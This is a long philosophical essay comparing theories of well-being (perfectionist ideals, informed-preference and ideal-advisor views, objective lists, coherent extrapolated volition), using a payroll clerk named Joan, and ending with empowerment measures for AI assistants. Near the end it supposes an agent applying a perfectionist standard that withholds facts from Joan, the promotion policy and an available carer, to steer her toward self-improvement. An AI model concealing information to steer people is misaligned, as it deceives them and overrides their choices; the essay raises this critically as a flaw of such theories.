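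Eden Lin's *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017) argues that newborn babies can fare well or badly before they can have any sophisticated attitudes. Lin uses this against nearly every existing theory on which something is good for a person only if that person has the right favourable attitude toward it. The argument is strong against the view that people must value whatever benefits them, since babies can't value anything, but weaker against Fanciullo's version, because a baby can enjoy being fed. If Arneson and Lin are right that benefits don't require such an attitude, the whole ideal survives this objection. But that would only show that the carpenter's boredom doesn't settle whether chemistry would benefit him, without giving him a reason to think it would.

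Fletcher takes a middle position in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013), listing goods that involve the person's own attitudes: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Nobody can have a friend without caring about him, for example, so a person can't be completely indifferent to their own friendships. If an idealised-standard theorist admitted only goods of this kind, goodness would remain, because being virtuous involves caring about the right things. Power would count mainly when someone used it to achieve one of their goals, and knowledge isn't on Fletcher's list.

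In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person in Rawls's political sense, which requires, among other things, the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. They don't think any current system has this capacity. A critic might object that nothing could be good for an unfeeling system, because everything leaves it cold. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that the worry about alienation is "fundamentally liberal", because its force comes mainly from the thought that agents are the authority on their own good and that philosophers overreach when they say otherwise. It would therefore be perverse to use this objection to overrule a system that had settled on scientific research as its good.

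They also note that some philosophers understand alienation as a poor fit with an agent's aims and values, not as a lack of feeling. An unfeeling system could have aims that fitted together well. Fanciullo would not accept this as enough. He discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is simply disposed to turn on any radio he sees, though he gets no pleasure from it and sees no point in it. Turning on radios doesn't seem to do him any good, and Fanciullo thinks pursuing goals would do no good for any being without feelings, however serious the goals. The radio man is a poor comparison for a system that could explain why its research mattered and give it up for good reasons. But it is much less clear whether these abilities are enough for the research to benefit the system.

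If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right about the motive, an idealised-standard theorist can keep the whole ideal and concede that people have authority over their own lives. Chemistry might then be good for the carpenter, though an agent that respected his authority would leave him to decide. But the objection doesn't seem to be only about authority. Suppose a biographer writes, long after Ann's death, that her tedious job was in itself good for her. The claim still seems false, even though the biographer is no longer trying to tell Ann how to live.

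### Pleasure, pain and beings far from the ideal

Power, knowledge and goodness don't obviously include feeling well, and the omission matters most when someone is in pain. Haybron mentions children with leukaemia. Suppose a dose of morphine relieves one such girl's pain but makes her too drowsy to read or talk. The morphine is obviously good for her, but it moves her further from the ideal, because she can do less and is learning less, and her goodness hasn't changed.

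A perfectionist may answer that severe pain also prevents people from thinking and acting, so relieving it usually restores their abilities. That is often true, but Haybron thinks it reverses the explanation, since one excellent reason to restore a patient's functioning is to end her suffering. He considers several other ways an Aristotelian might explain why pleasure matters. Pleasure might be an ingredient that completes an excellent activity, but Haybron finds it hard to believe that it matters only because it helps people function well. Or it might itself be a kind of excellent mental functioning, with suffering as the corresponding failure. But the girl's suffering seems bad because of how it feels, and something that felt nothing could also function badly. Finally, pleasure might be a bonus that comes with excellent activity. That doesn't explain why it is a bonus, and Haybron thinks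 pleasure is a large part of well-being itself.

Michael Hayes's *Finding Pleasure and Satisfaction in Perfectionism* (2021) draws a better explanation from Aquinas, who holds that human beings have natural inclinations, that something is good insofar as it fulfils one, and that pleasure arises when an inclination attains its object. Hayes therefore argues that, on at least some perfectionist views, pleasure and the satisfaction of desire contribute directly to well-being. He compares pleasure to the sound of a piano string. A string that sounds unimpeded when struck has successfully produced its note, even if the note is wrong for the piece. Similarly, a drunk man's pleasure in his tenth beer is good in itself, though he may well be worse off for having drunk it.

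This also allows perfectionists to count as good what Arneson calls "cheap thrills", such as riding a roller coaster, which take no effort and develop no talent. But it explains pleasure better than pain. If suffering were only the absence of some perfection, it would be hard to see why agony is so much worse than numbness. Haybron cites Mark Murphy's observation that pain seems to be something real in its own right, not merely a lack of something else. A scale from 0 for no pleasure to 1 for perfect pleasure has no negative values to represent the girl's pain before she gets her morphine.

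Hayes's solution also depends on human appetites. A cold drink after a softball game satisfies the carpenter's thirst, but a perfect being is never thirsty. So an idealised-standard theorist who follows Hayes has to compare people with a perfected human. The theorist could instead keep the perfect being and add joy to its description, since Aquinas and many others have thought that God is perfectly happy. Joy would then be the ideal's fourth dimension and the only one that explained why the girl should have morphine, so a hedonist would say that the other three were unnecessary.

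Newborns are a harder case for this standard than for most of its rivals. Lin argues in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare* that theories which require a lot of psychological sophistication are false of newborns, so we should think they are false of us too. He is arguing against other theories, but one can adapt the argument to this one. Imagine one baby who is warm and fed, and another with a painful ear infection. Neither knows much, controls much or is morally good, so they are about equally far from a perfect being. Yet the first baby is plainly doing better. An agent that cared only about closeness to perfection would treat the infection mainly because it might damage the second baby's hearing and so hold back her education.

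The natural reply is to give each kind of creature its own ideal. A dog is then doing well if its life is close to that of a flourishing dog, and it no longer matters that it can't do algebra. Haybron sees something right in this, because many people find it sad if a lion never gets to hunt. He thinks they are sad because the lion is missing out, not because it is a poor specimen of a lion. An agent might struggle to tell these views apart in practice, since letting the lion hunt would help on either one.

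The reply works less well for people with severe cognitive disabilities. Consider a woman who will never speak or live on her own, but who is cheerful, loves swimming and music, and has a devoted family. If the ideal is a perfected human, she is very far from it, so the theory implies that her life is going terribly. Her family may reasonably think it is going well. The theorist could instead compare her with the best life open to someone with her capacities, but this would understate the harm of losing capacities. Suppose a professor has a stroke that leaves her with the same abilities as this woman, and she eventually becomes just as cheerful. Her new ideal is much lower, so she would be as close to it as she used to be to the old one, and the stroke would have done her no lasting harm. To avoid this, the theorist could measure the professor against what she was once able to do. But the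 theorist would then need to explain why we shouldn't measure the other woman against what she might have been able to do if her brain had developed differently.

A theorist could also apply different theories of well-being to different beings. *In defence of welfare subjectivism*, a draft paper, responds to Lin by making well-being depend on people's judgments about what is good for them if they can make such judgments, and otherwise on their desires. An idealised-standard theorist could similarly apply the ideal only to those able to understand and pursue it, and say that babies and dogs do well by being healthy and content. Fanciullo objects to this kind of split because we seem to mean the same thing when we call happiness good for a baby and good for ourselves. The split is also awkward for an agent deciding what to promote, because children gradually become capable of pursuing ideals,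 and it is hard to believe that comfort at some point stops being good for them in itself.

### Becoming someone else

If each kind of creature has its own ideal, an agent that wants to benefit a dog should help it live well as a dog, not try to turn it into a philosopher. Aristotle thought something similar about human beings and gods. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1159a) he asks whether people really wish their friends the greatest goods, such as being gods. He has just said that a god is too far above us to be our friend, so a man whose wish came true would lose the friendship. He also gives a less selfish reason not to wish for this. If you wish someone well for his own sake, he has to remain the sort of being he is, so you will wish him the greatest goods he can have as a human being. Later (1166a) he says that nobody would choose to have everything on condition of becoming someone else.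 He adds that God already possesses the good, presumably meaning that this doesn't help the rest of us.

Aristotle's remarks cover two possibilities. The carpenter might cease to exist and be replaced by a godlike being, in which case he wouldn't benefit. Or he might survive with his memories but no longer care about anything he cares about now. Suppose an agent could rewire the carpenter's brain overnight, so that he woke up a brilliant chemist who found carpentry and softball tedious. He would be closer to perfect knowledge, and he would love his work. Fanciullo's condition wouldn't rule this out, because the new knowledge would delight him. Still, probably no one who cared about the carpenter would want this for him.

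Near the end of the same work, Aristotle seems to reverse his advice. He tells his readers to ignore people who say that mortals should think mortal thoughts, and to make themselves immortal as far as they can. He argues that the intellect, the divine part of us, is what each of us most truly is. If so, people who become more godlike through contemplation are becoming more themselves. This would preserve nearly all of the original ideal, but we would have to believe that the carpenter is mostly intellect, and that his friendships and his skill with his hands are less truly his.

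Aquinas faces a similar difficulty. He held that perfect happiness is a vision of God's essence, and that human beings can't reach it by their natural powers, so God has to raise them to it. *Aquinas's Shiny Happy People (2015)* considers the problems this doctrine creates for his accounts of knowledge, ethics and human nature. The more the vision exceeds what human minds can do, the harder it is to describe as the perfection of a human being.

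Martha Nussbaum thinks that trying to leave human limits behind is a mistake. In *Transcending Humanity*, an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990), she discusses Odysseus, who turns down the goddess Calypso's offer of immortality to go home to his ageing wife. She argues that many human excellences only make sense for beings with limits. A soldier who can't die can't risk his life for his friends, and a runner who can be anywhere at will does nothing impressive by running. She still thinks people should aim higher than mediocrity, and favours a kind of transcendence within human life, in which they become more perceptive and more generous than they usually are.

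Setting a lower maximum is not enough. If courage depends on being vulnerable, making someone less vulnerable may remove part of what is excellent about her, even though a perfect being is not vulnerable at all. On Nussbaum's view, more power is therefore not always progress, and the best amount for a human being may be well short of the most she could have.

Adams agrees that human beings can't have complete goodness, but he thinks that the possibilities of human goodness are open-ended and can go beyond what has seemed normal or natural. He uses Gandhi as an example of a saint but condemns his treatment of his family. Nussbaum asks whether the objectionable parts of Gandhi's life might have made his valuable work psychologically possible. Adams replies that Gandhi might have been as successful a leader if he had judged better which of his desires he most needed to restrain. He thinks Gandhi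 deeply distrusted his physical appetites but was less suspicious of his appetite for power. He doubts that any effective leader could distrust the appetite for power as deeply as Gandhi distrusted his physical appetites. Adams respects asceticism but prefers to love the transcendent good by loving finite things, such as other people.

Neither of them can be sure how Gandhi would have turned out with different desires. But Nussbaum's question is a good one for anyone who plans to improve people, because a person's virtues may be inseparable from the rest of his character. Adams's own position restricts the ideal only mildly. People can become excellent in ways nobody has tried before, as long as they don't expect to be excellent in every way.

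Nick Bostrom defends much more drastic changes in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He calls a being posthuman if its capacity for healthy life, thought or emotion greatly exceeds what any current human being could reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be extremely good, and that it could be very good for human beings to become posthuman. He also lists conditions that would make it easier for someone to survive the change as the same person. For example, the changes would be gradual, and she would freely choose each one. She would gain capacities without losing the ones she had, and keep her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships.

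Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010). His view, which he calls species-relativism, is that experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. A human being could therefore be right not to want a posthuman's life, even if the posthuman is right to love it.

The title of Bostrom's paper suggests a reply. A six-year-old girl who loves her dolls might be horrified to learn that in ten years she won't want to play with them, but growing up is normally good for her. So people can benefit from a change that will replace many of their concerns, even if they don't look forward to it. Agar can answer that adulthood is part of a normal human life and being posthuman isn't. But he would then be assuming that the normal course of human life limits what is good for human beings, which Bostrom denies.

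Bostrom's conditions seem more useful than Agar's boundary, partly because they also apply to changes that have nothing to do with technology. It matters more that the person chooses each step and keeps much of what she already cares about than that she changes gradually, since a cult can also change someone gradually. If the carpenter becomes curious about why some staircases creak, takes an evening class in engineering, and still plays softball on Saturdays, he has moved a little closer to perfect knowledge and can see for himself why it was worth doing. Waking up as a chemist would bring him much closer to the ideal, but it fails nearly all Bostrom's conditions.

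On this approach, what is good for someone depends on where he starts. The ideal still suggests a direction, and there is no fixed limit to how far he could go. But two people equally far from perfection may have different next steps, and some routes towards it would benefit neither of them. To choose a step for the carpenter, an agent would have to know what he cares about now, which a description of a perfect being doesn't include.

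## Comparing its advice with that of preference-based and objective-list theories

Preference-based theories start from what a person cares about now. A description of a perfect being leaves this out, and so does an objective list, at least in its simplest form. All these theories often favour the same things, such as health and a decent income, so their differences are easiest to see when every option is respectable.

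Joan, a 52-year-old payroll clerk, has three free evenings a week now that her children have left home. She could study statistics at the local college, join a choir, or look after her uncle Ted, who is housebound and rude. She most wants to take the course, but only because she thinks it will get her promoted, and her employer in fact promotes people by seniority. She would love the choir, but she wrongly assumes that it wouldn't accept her. She wants to help Ted because he helped to bring her up and nobody else visits him, but she doesn't enjoy his company and usually loses her temper after an hour.

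Suppose perfection scores 1 on each dimension. Suppose also that a year of statistics would raise Joan's knowledge by 0.08, a year of patient visits to Ted would raise her goodness by 0.05, and a year in the choir would raise her power by 0.03, since singing in harmony is a new ability. If the three dimensions count equally, the idealised standard ranks statistics first, Ted second and the choir last. If goodness counts more than 1.6 times as much as each of the others, Ted comes first. The choir comes last in both cases, because the calculation leaves out how much she would love it.

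### From what Joan wants to what she would advise

On the simplest preference theory, the more Joan wants something, the better it is for her, so the course comes first, Ted second and the choir last. The idealised standard gave the same ranking when power, knowledge and goodness were weighted equally, but for a different reason. Joan's own reason for putting the course first is a bad one, because she wants it for a promotion she won't get.

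The usual remedy is to count only informed desires. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how much this requires. Joan should know the facts about both the course and the alternatives, because the course may look less attractive next to a choir that would accept her. She has to be able to understand what she learns, and she may need to experience each option, since nobody knows how a film will affect them until they have seen it. She must also reason properly from her goals to how to achieve them.

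Richard Brandt described a procedure of this kind, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that the patient draws on the science of the day, publicly available evidence and the principles of logic. She repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that might affect her desires, but nobody tells her what to value. For Brandt, a thing is good if she would desire it after this treatment. Joan would presumably stop wanting the course once she had pictured herself with a certificate but still at the same desk.

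However, a fully informed person doesn't have the same needs as an ignorant one. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. Her fully informed self wouldn't want to look it up, because she would already know. Similarly, a fully informed Joan would already know statistics and wouldn't want to take a course in it, but this is no reason for the real Joan not to take one.

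Peter Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986) solves this problem by making the informed self an adviser. On his view, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. So the informed Joan considers Joan as she is, with her job, her temper and her uncle, and asks what that woman should want, rather than which evening class she herself would enjoy.

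In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) defends the instrumental conception of rationality as the clearest one available. On this conception, people have reasons to do what advances their ends. Joan's adviser can therefore tell her that the course won't get her promoted, but can't show by reason alone that knowledge matters more than singing. Railton also thinks that no one kind of life is likely to be appropriate for everyone, so Joan's adviser could recommend the choir while her neighbour's recommends statistics.

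Given the facts about Joan, her adviser would probably rank the choir first, Ted second and the course last. This is the reverse of her current preferences if she now ranks Ted second.

### Copying the ideal self or taking its advice

Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, argues for advice with an example adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player suffers a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the real player walked over, she couldn't stop herself from hitting her opponent.

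Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, uses the case to contrast two models. On the exemplar model, the player has reason to do what her rational self would do in her place, which is to shake hands. On the adviser model, she has reason to do what her rational self, knowing how angry she is, would want her to do, which is to leave the court and calm down. Smith and Tubert discuss reasons for action in general, not just reasons of self-interest, but the same distinction applies to what is good for someone.

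An idealised-standard theorist could easily make the exemplar mistake, because the theory is about resemblance to a perfect being. Such a being would sit with Ted all evening without raising its voice. If Joan tried to do the same, she would be shouting by eight o'clock and would not gain the 0.05 expected from patient visits. The theorist can avoid this mistake by asking which option would leave Joan closest to the ideal, given how she will actually behave. That might be visiting Ted for forty minutes and then going home. A sensible adviser would recommend the same thing, and would also need to know about Joan's temper.

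The adviser must also decide which of Joan's desires to accept. Tubert distinguishes motivated desires, which depend on other desires, from unmotivated ones, which don't. Someone who wants to take the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach should stop wanting to take it if the bus doesn't go there. But if she simply woke up wanting to be at the beach, there is no faulty reasoning to correct. The adviser therefore treats Joan's unmotivated desires as part of her circumstances.

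The adviser drops Joan's desire to study statistics because it is motivated by her desire for promotion, but keeps her desire to sing because it doesn't depend on anything else. On an idealised standard, by contrast, Joan's love of singing has no special authority, and she might be better off without it if it keeps her from learning mathematics. But the adviser's respect for unmotivated desires also has a drawback. If Rawls's mathematician has an unmotivated desire to count blades of grass, her adviser has to take that desire as given.

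### Objections to the informed adviser

Velleman doubts that there is a single answer to what someone would want if she pictured all the facts vividly, because she could picture the same fact in different ways. Joan could picture Ted as an old man alone at a window or as the person who called her a thief last Tuesday. Both pictures are accurate and vivid, but they might lead her to want different things.

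Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson set out four of his objections. One is that Joan's outlook changes over time, so her informed selves at 52, at 53 and so on may give conflicting advice. Listening to only one would be arbitrary, and it is unclear how to combine their advice.

Sobel objects that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. To avoid this bias, the adviser might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it, and the sudden return of so many memories might drive the adviser mad.

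Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser who is used to perfection might think the real person would be better off dead. We might think the same about ourselves after severe brain damage, because comparing that life with the one we had lost could make it look worthless even if it was worth living.

Connie Rosati develops a similar worry about coherence. Norlin (1995), reviewing her work, explains that choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change what one is like, whereas choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness does. An adviser would have to change so completely to appreciate both lives fully that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

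Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. The adviser needs empathy to know how Joan's friends feel when she criticises them. If the real Joan has no empathy, she may not care what this more empathetic person wants for her. Norlin compares her to a woman who hates chocolate and is told that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would like her to order the pie.

Norlin adds that these arguments apply only to advisers who know everything about the options. We could ask instead what someone would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing. This seems right for practical purposes, because Joan only needs to read her employer's promotion policy and go to one rehearsal, not live every possible life.

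Not all of these objections apply to an ideal state. Nobody has to predict what a perfect being would feel after hearing about Ted, so Velleman's doubt doesn't arise. The implications of an ideal also don't change with age, though people who weigh power, knowledge and goodness differently will disagree about what they are. Incoherence is a less serious problem too. An adviser who can't exist has no preferences to report, but Joan can still gain knowledge without losing anything else, even if perfect knowledge is impossible.

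The objection about authority is stronger against a theory that appeals to an ideal state. Joan's informed self at least began with Joan's desires, but a perfect being may have nothing in common with her. If she can disregard her informed self, she can certainly disregard a perfect being. The theorist can reply that authority isn't required, because a person's good doesn't depend on what moves her. But this reply gives up the main attraction of the preference-based approach and requires rejecting the alienation objection.

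Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests reducing the gap by counting personal ideals among a person's motives. Rosati complained that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, although someone may have ideals that conflict with them. On Beaulieu's proposal, if Joan wishes she were more patient, then growing more patient can be good for her even on a preference-based theory. But this depends on her having that wish, and she may not wish to know more statistics.

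Shemmer raises another problem for both kinds of theory. An adviser needs some standard for deciding what to want for the real person. If the informed Joan wants a life of leisure for herself and hard work for the real Joan, she may just dislike the real Joan, so her wish doesn't show that hard work is good for the real Joan. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

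An idealised standard may be circular in a similar way. Perfect goodness presumably includes benevolence, which includes wanting people to be well off. If being well off means being close to perfection, then a benevolent Joan wants Ted to gain power, knowledge and the desire that others gain them too. The definition isn't empty, because power and knowledge give it some content. But it is strange to say that being kind to an old man who would like some soup means wanting him to be closer to perfection.

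Shemmer's own solution requires that the adviser's recommendations be reasonable, and that someone the real person has good reason to trust could in principle see why they make sense. Suppose a man's informed self has converted to a religion on evidence that permits conversion but doesn't require it. The informed self may want the real man to convert too, but Shemmer thinks he couldn't justify this to someone who still has good reason not to. The restriction makes the theory more coherent, but Shemmer concludes that its account of a person's good no longer matches our ordinary idea of well-being.

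### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to AI. The AI would rely on the wishes people would share if they not only knew more and thought faster, but were also "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to be turned into paperclips, but might not agree about pizza toppings.

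Joan's choice of how to spend her evenings is probably more like a choice of pizza toppings. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might include letting her decide, but they are unlikely to cover the choir. To rank her options, an agent would have to extrapolate Joan's own wishes. Muehlhauser and Williamson call this Personal CEV, and think that working out what humanity wants might require at least a partial version of it.

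They see an important difference between CEV and ideal-advisor theories. Railton was trying to say what a person's good is, so his theory has to give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is a method for finding out what is good for someone, and a method can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. In the terms used earlier, personal CEV is closer to a decision procedure than to a criterion.

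For example, Muehlhauser and Williamson consider a parliament, an idea inspired by Nick Bostrom. An AI system simulates versions of Joan who have developed in different ways from different starting times, and some of them vote and make trades. A Joan who has spent years singing might give up one evening to a Joan who regrets neglecting Ted. The parliament avoids three of Sobel's four objections because it has a way to combine conflicting views and no one has to live several lives and forget them.

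It less clearly avoids the fourth, since members who have lived splendid lives might still look down on the real Joan. Muehlhauser and Williamson add that no member would have experienced every life, that many of the simulated Joans might be mad, and that accurate simulations might be beings we owe something to. A reader also asked why voting should settle conflicts within one person when people don't accept it as a final solution to conflicts between people. Counting the Joans' votes doesn't show whether two evenings of singing are worth more to one Joan than one evening with Ted is to another.

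Replying to Sobel in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky suggested that the adviser's contempt for ordinary life may come from the human tendency to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. An adviser without this tendency wouldn't see Joan's life as a terrible fall from its own. Another commenter thought that an adviser who found her life so limited should recommend raising her to its own level. The CEV process would then produce something like an idealised standard, and this would raise the question of whether the improved being would still be Joan.

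Yudkowsky compares the design problem to writing a chess program. A programmer can define a winning position precisely and have the program search for moves that lead to one, but telling it to make good moves is useless. He thinks CEV could in principle be specified similarly, because an AI system can observe how people decide, build a model of this, and replace the false beliefs in that model with true ones. Naming an ideal in advance, as in an instruction to bring Joan closer to perfect goodness, is more like telling the chess program to make good moves.

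CEV also protects against omissions, since extrapolating Joan's wishes might reveal that she cares about singing even if nobody thought to mention music. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend ideal-preference theories for machine ethics partly because human values are complex and hard to specify.

But a designer who doesn't specify the outcome in advance can't promise what it will be. People who reject grass-counting as a good life can rule it out when they describe an ideal, whereas with CEV they have to hope that extrapolation will exclude it. Yudkowsky also admits that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and not trivial to turn into coherent advice. Agreement between people isn't guaranteed either. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating moral preferences*, considers whether idealised advisers might still rank the same options differently, and what would follow for ethics if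 they did.

### Ideals drawn from a person's own attitudes

A theory can also describe an ideal life in advance and still take its content from the person, as John Rawls's does. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) explains that, on Rawls's theory, the ideal life for someone is the one she would prefer as a whole if she were fully informed and deliberated rationally. Her well-being depends on how her actual life compares with that one. This resembles the approximation model, but the ideal is a life that she would choose.

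Raibley asks when Joan is supposed to make the choice. At 18, she might prefer the life of a touring singer. At 52, she might prefer a safe job and a good choir, and at 85 she might wish she had spent more time with Ted. Her tastes could change in this way even if she were fully informed throughout.

Raibley's more serious objection is that the second-best life may not look much like the best one. Suppose Joan would have chosen to be a touring singer with no family ties. She can't have that life now, but she could make her own more like it by ignoring Ted. This would probably make her worse off. So copying the details of an ideal that Joan would choose can mislead an agent, just as copying the details of a perfect being can.

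Tiberius builds the ideal from values instead of a single choice. A person values something when she has a fairly stable pattern of emotions and motives towards it and sees it as relevant to how her life is going. Her life goes well to the extent that she fulfils her values, provided that they suit her emotionally and she can realise them together. A woman with anorexia may value thinness above everything, but this value conflicts with her health and perhaps with staying alive, so it has no place in a life that fulfils her values over time.

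A person may be more fulfilled by balancing several values than by pursuing one as far as possible. Tiberius imagines Bob, who cares about his work and his family. He might be better off doing fairly well at both than abandoning either, partly because working all the time would damage his health and even his work. Tiberius also thinks that each person has a set of roughly equally good lives rather than a single best one, and that the set changes as she makes choices. A young woman might do equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker, but not after she has practised law for twenty years.

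Joan values her family, and her wish for promotion seems to come from a wish to be good at something. Tiberius discusses a similar case, in which Jane values creativity and writes novels but has no talent for writing them. A friend might help her find another way to be creative. Likewise, Joan could become good at singing. Choir on two evenings and a short visit to Ted on the third would be a good plan, and one evening of choir and two short visits might be about as good. The course ranks last unless she comes to care about statistics.

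Tiberius's ideal is much less demanding than perfection, and it doesn't make Joan look like a failure by comparing her with a god. But if she valued nothing beyond her job and the television, she could do well by this standard as long as those values suited her and lasted, whereas an idealised-standard theorist can say that she would be missing something.

Tiberius also advises on when to override someone's values for her own sake. The values should be truly harmful, she should be able to change them, and the helper should know enough about both. The helper should also have the right relationship with her, which depends on trust, intimacy, tact and how far their lives are intertwined. Joan's plan to study statistics is a waste of time but hardly dangerous. A helper should therefore tell her about the promotion policy and mention that the choir takes beginners, without pressing her further.

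### Lists that don't explain their entries

On an objective-list theory, Joan's attitudes matter less. If the list contains knowledge, achievement, the appreciation of beauty and friendship, the choir probably does best, because it offers the last three. The course offers knowledge and perhaps some achievement. Ted is not much of a friend, so he comes last. If virtue is on the list too, he might come first, depending on how much it counts.

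Joan could reasonably ask why virtue should or shouldn't be on a list. Raibley complains that lists lack unity, because their defenders don't satisfactorily explain what the entries have in common. Requiring people to want or enjoy the listed goods might explain why Joan gets nothing from a dull statistics course, but it still doesn't explain why enjoying Bach should be on the list and enjoying gossip shouldn't.

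Raibley considers the answer, which he associates with Adams, that the entries all involve pursuing or enjoying what is excellent. This gives the list some unity, but Raibley thinks it has a drawback. If excellent things give people reasons to pursue them regardless of what they care about, then there are objective values of a kind that J. L. Mackie found too "queer" to believe in. Defenders of objective values won't see this as much of a drawback, since they think such values exist.

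An idealised-standard theorist who says that knowledge is on the list because a perfect being has it only moves the list into the description of the ideal. Theologians count knowledge among a perfect being's attributes because it is better to have than to lack, and calling such attributes perfections doesn't explain why they are better to have.

The ideal would explain more if we could describe it without first deciding what is good. If Adams is right that God exists and that excellence consists in resembling him, God's nature explains why knowledge and beauty are excellent. If human nature makes things good for people, it could explain why knowledge is good for them. Both explanations rest on claims that many people reject, and an ideal that exists only in thought can't provide the first explanation. Someone who stipulates that the ideal consists of power, knowledge and goodness hasn't explained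 why those things are good.

In practice, if such a theorist and a list theorist agree on what belongs on the list and how to weigh the entries, their agents will give Joan the same advice.

### Where agents would act differently

With the facts as given, the theories rank Joan's options as follows. The list used here doesn't include virtue.

| Theory | Ranking | Reason for the first choice |
|---|---|---|
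| Simple preference theory | Statistics, Ted, choir | She most wants to take the course |
| Ideal-advisor theory | Choir, Ted, statistics | She loves singing, and the course won't get her promoted |
| Tiberius's theory | Choir and Ted in several combinations, then statistics | Both fulfil values that she can keep |
| Objective list | Choir, statistics, Ted | It offers beauty, achievement and friendship |
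| Idealised standard, equal weights | Statistics, Ted, choir | The course teaches her the most |
| Idealised standard, goodness weighted heavily | Ted, statistics, choir | Patient care makes her a better person |

An idealised-standard theorist who follows Adams in counting only the enjoyment of excellent things would also put the choir first. The disagreement about singing is therefore mainly about whether the ideal has to be something Joan enjoys, and only partly about whether to use an ideal at all.

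The theories differ more sharply over the promotion policy, which Joan's adviser knows about and she does not. An agent that follows the simple preference theory would expect Joan to drop the course if she heard about the policy, so it would have no reason to recommend the course. An agent that uses the idealised standard with equal weights has some reason to keep quiet, because her mistake will get her to study statistics. If it told her, she would learn one small fact but miss a year's worth of probability theory. The designer could forbid deception, or give honesty more weight in the ideal. But including honesty in the ideal makes it good for Joan to be honest, and doesn't by itself require the agent to be honest with her.

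Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, points out that desires can be for one's own sake or for someone else's, as when a parent wants a child to win an award for the parent's sake or for the child's. Joan wants to visit Ted mainly for his sake. If only the desires she has for her own sake count towards her well-being, the visits may not benefit her much. Her adviser could still recommend them, but should say that they are for Ted's sake. On the idealised standard, the visits are good for Joan too, because they make her a better person.

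Suppose the agent could find Ted a paid carer whose company he preferred. On a preference-based theory, this would be good for Joan, who wants him to be looked after and would have another evening free to sing. An agent that cared only about her closeness to perfection would have a reason not to mention the carer, because Joan would lose her best opportunity to practise patience.

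## Finding quantities that an AI system could measure and promote

The amounts by which Joan's options would bring her closer to perfection, such as 0.08 for a year of statistics, were only illustrations. To improve her life, an AI system would have to estimate the real amounts from what it could observe, such as what she writes, what she does and how she answers questions. Researchers have mostly not tried to measure closeness to a perfect being, but they have measured things that resemble its parts. They have made the most progress with power. Ordinary tests measure knowledge, though AI assistance makes the results harder to interpret, and there is no generally accepted measure of goodness.

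### Power in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which describes how much an agent's actions can influence its future situation. They took it from information theory, where engineers use the same quantity for the most information that a telephone line can carry. Here the person's actions are the message, and the state of the world a few steps later is what arrives at the other end. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write it as

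E(s) = max I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s).

In this formula, s is the person's present situation, A is the sequence of actions she takes over a fixed number of steps, and S is the resulting state. H is uncertainty, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I is how much an observer's uncertainty about S falls when he learns A. "Max" means that we use the way of choosing actions that makes I largest. We do this only to score the situation, and don't assume that she really chooses this way.

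A woman stands in a hallway with four doors, each leading to a different room. If she is equally likely to use any of them, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up, and none once he knows which door she chose. Her empowerment is therefore 2 bits. If each room has four more doors to new rooms, she can reach 16 places in two steps, so her empowerment over two steps is 4 bits. If she can't get out of the hallway, her empowerment is 0 bits. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can bring about.

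Counting doors can give the wrong answer. If two of the four doors lead to the same room, she can reach only three rooms, and her empowerment is about 1.58 bits. If a doorman throws her into a random room whatever she does, she may end up in any of the four, but her empowerment is zero because her choice doesn't affect which one.

An agent can calculate all this without knowing which room she wants to be in. That is useful because people's goals are often hard to guess, as Du and colleagues showed in a simulated grid. Blocks trapped a simulated person who couldn't move them. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know her destination. One assistant tried to increase her empowerment, while others tried to infer her destination from her movements.

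When the person started in the centre of the grid, the empowerment assistant got her to her destination in every trial, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that chose between two possible destinations, one of them correct, also always succeeded and needed only 2.57 steps. But its success rate fell to 55% when the true destination wasn't on its list, and an assistant that considered every square succeeded only half the time. The assistants that inferred her goal sometimes put a block on the true destination. The person then stood beside it and waited, which gave the assistant no further clue. So it is better to infer someone's goal when one has a short, accurate list of candidates, and safer to increase her options otherwise.

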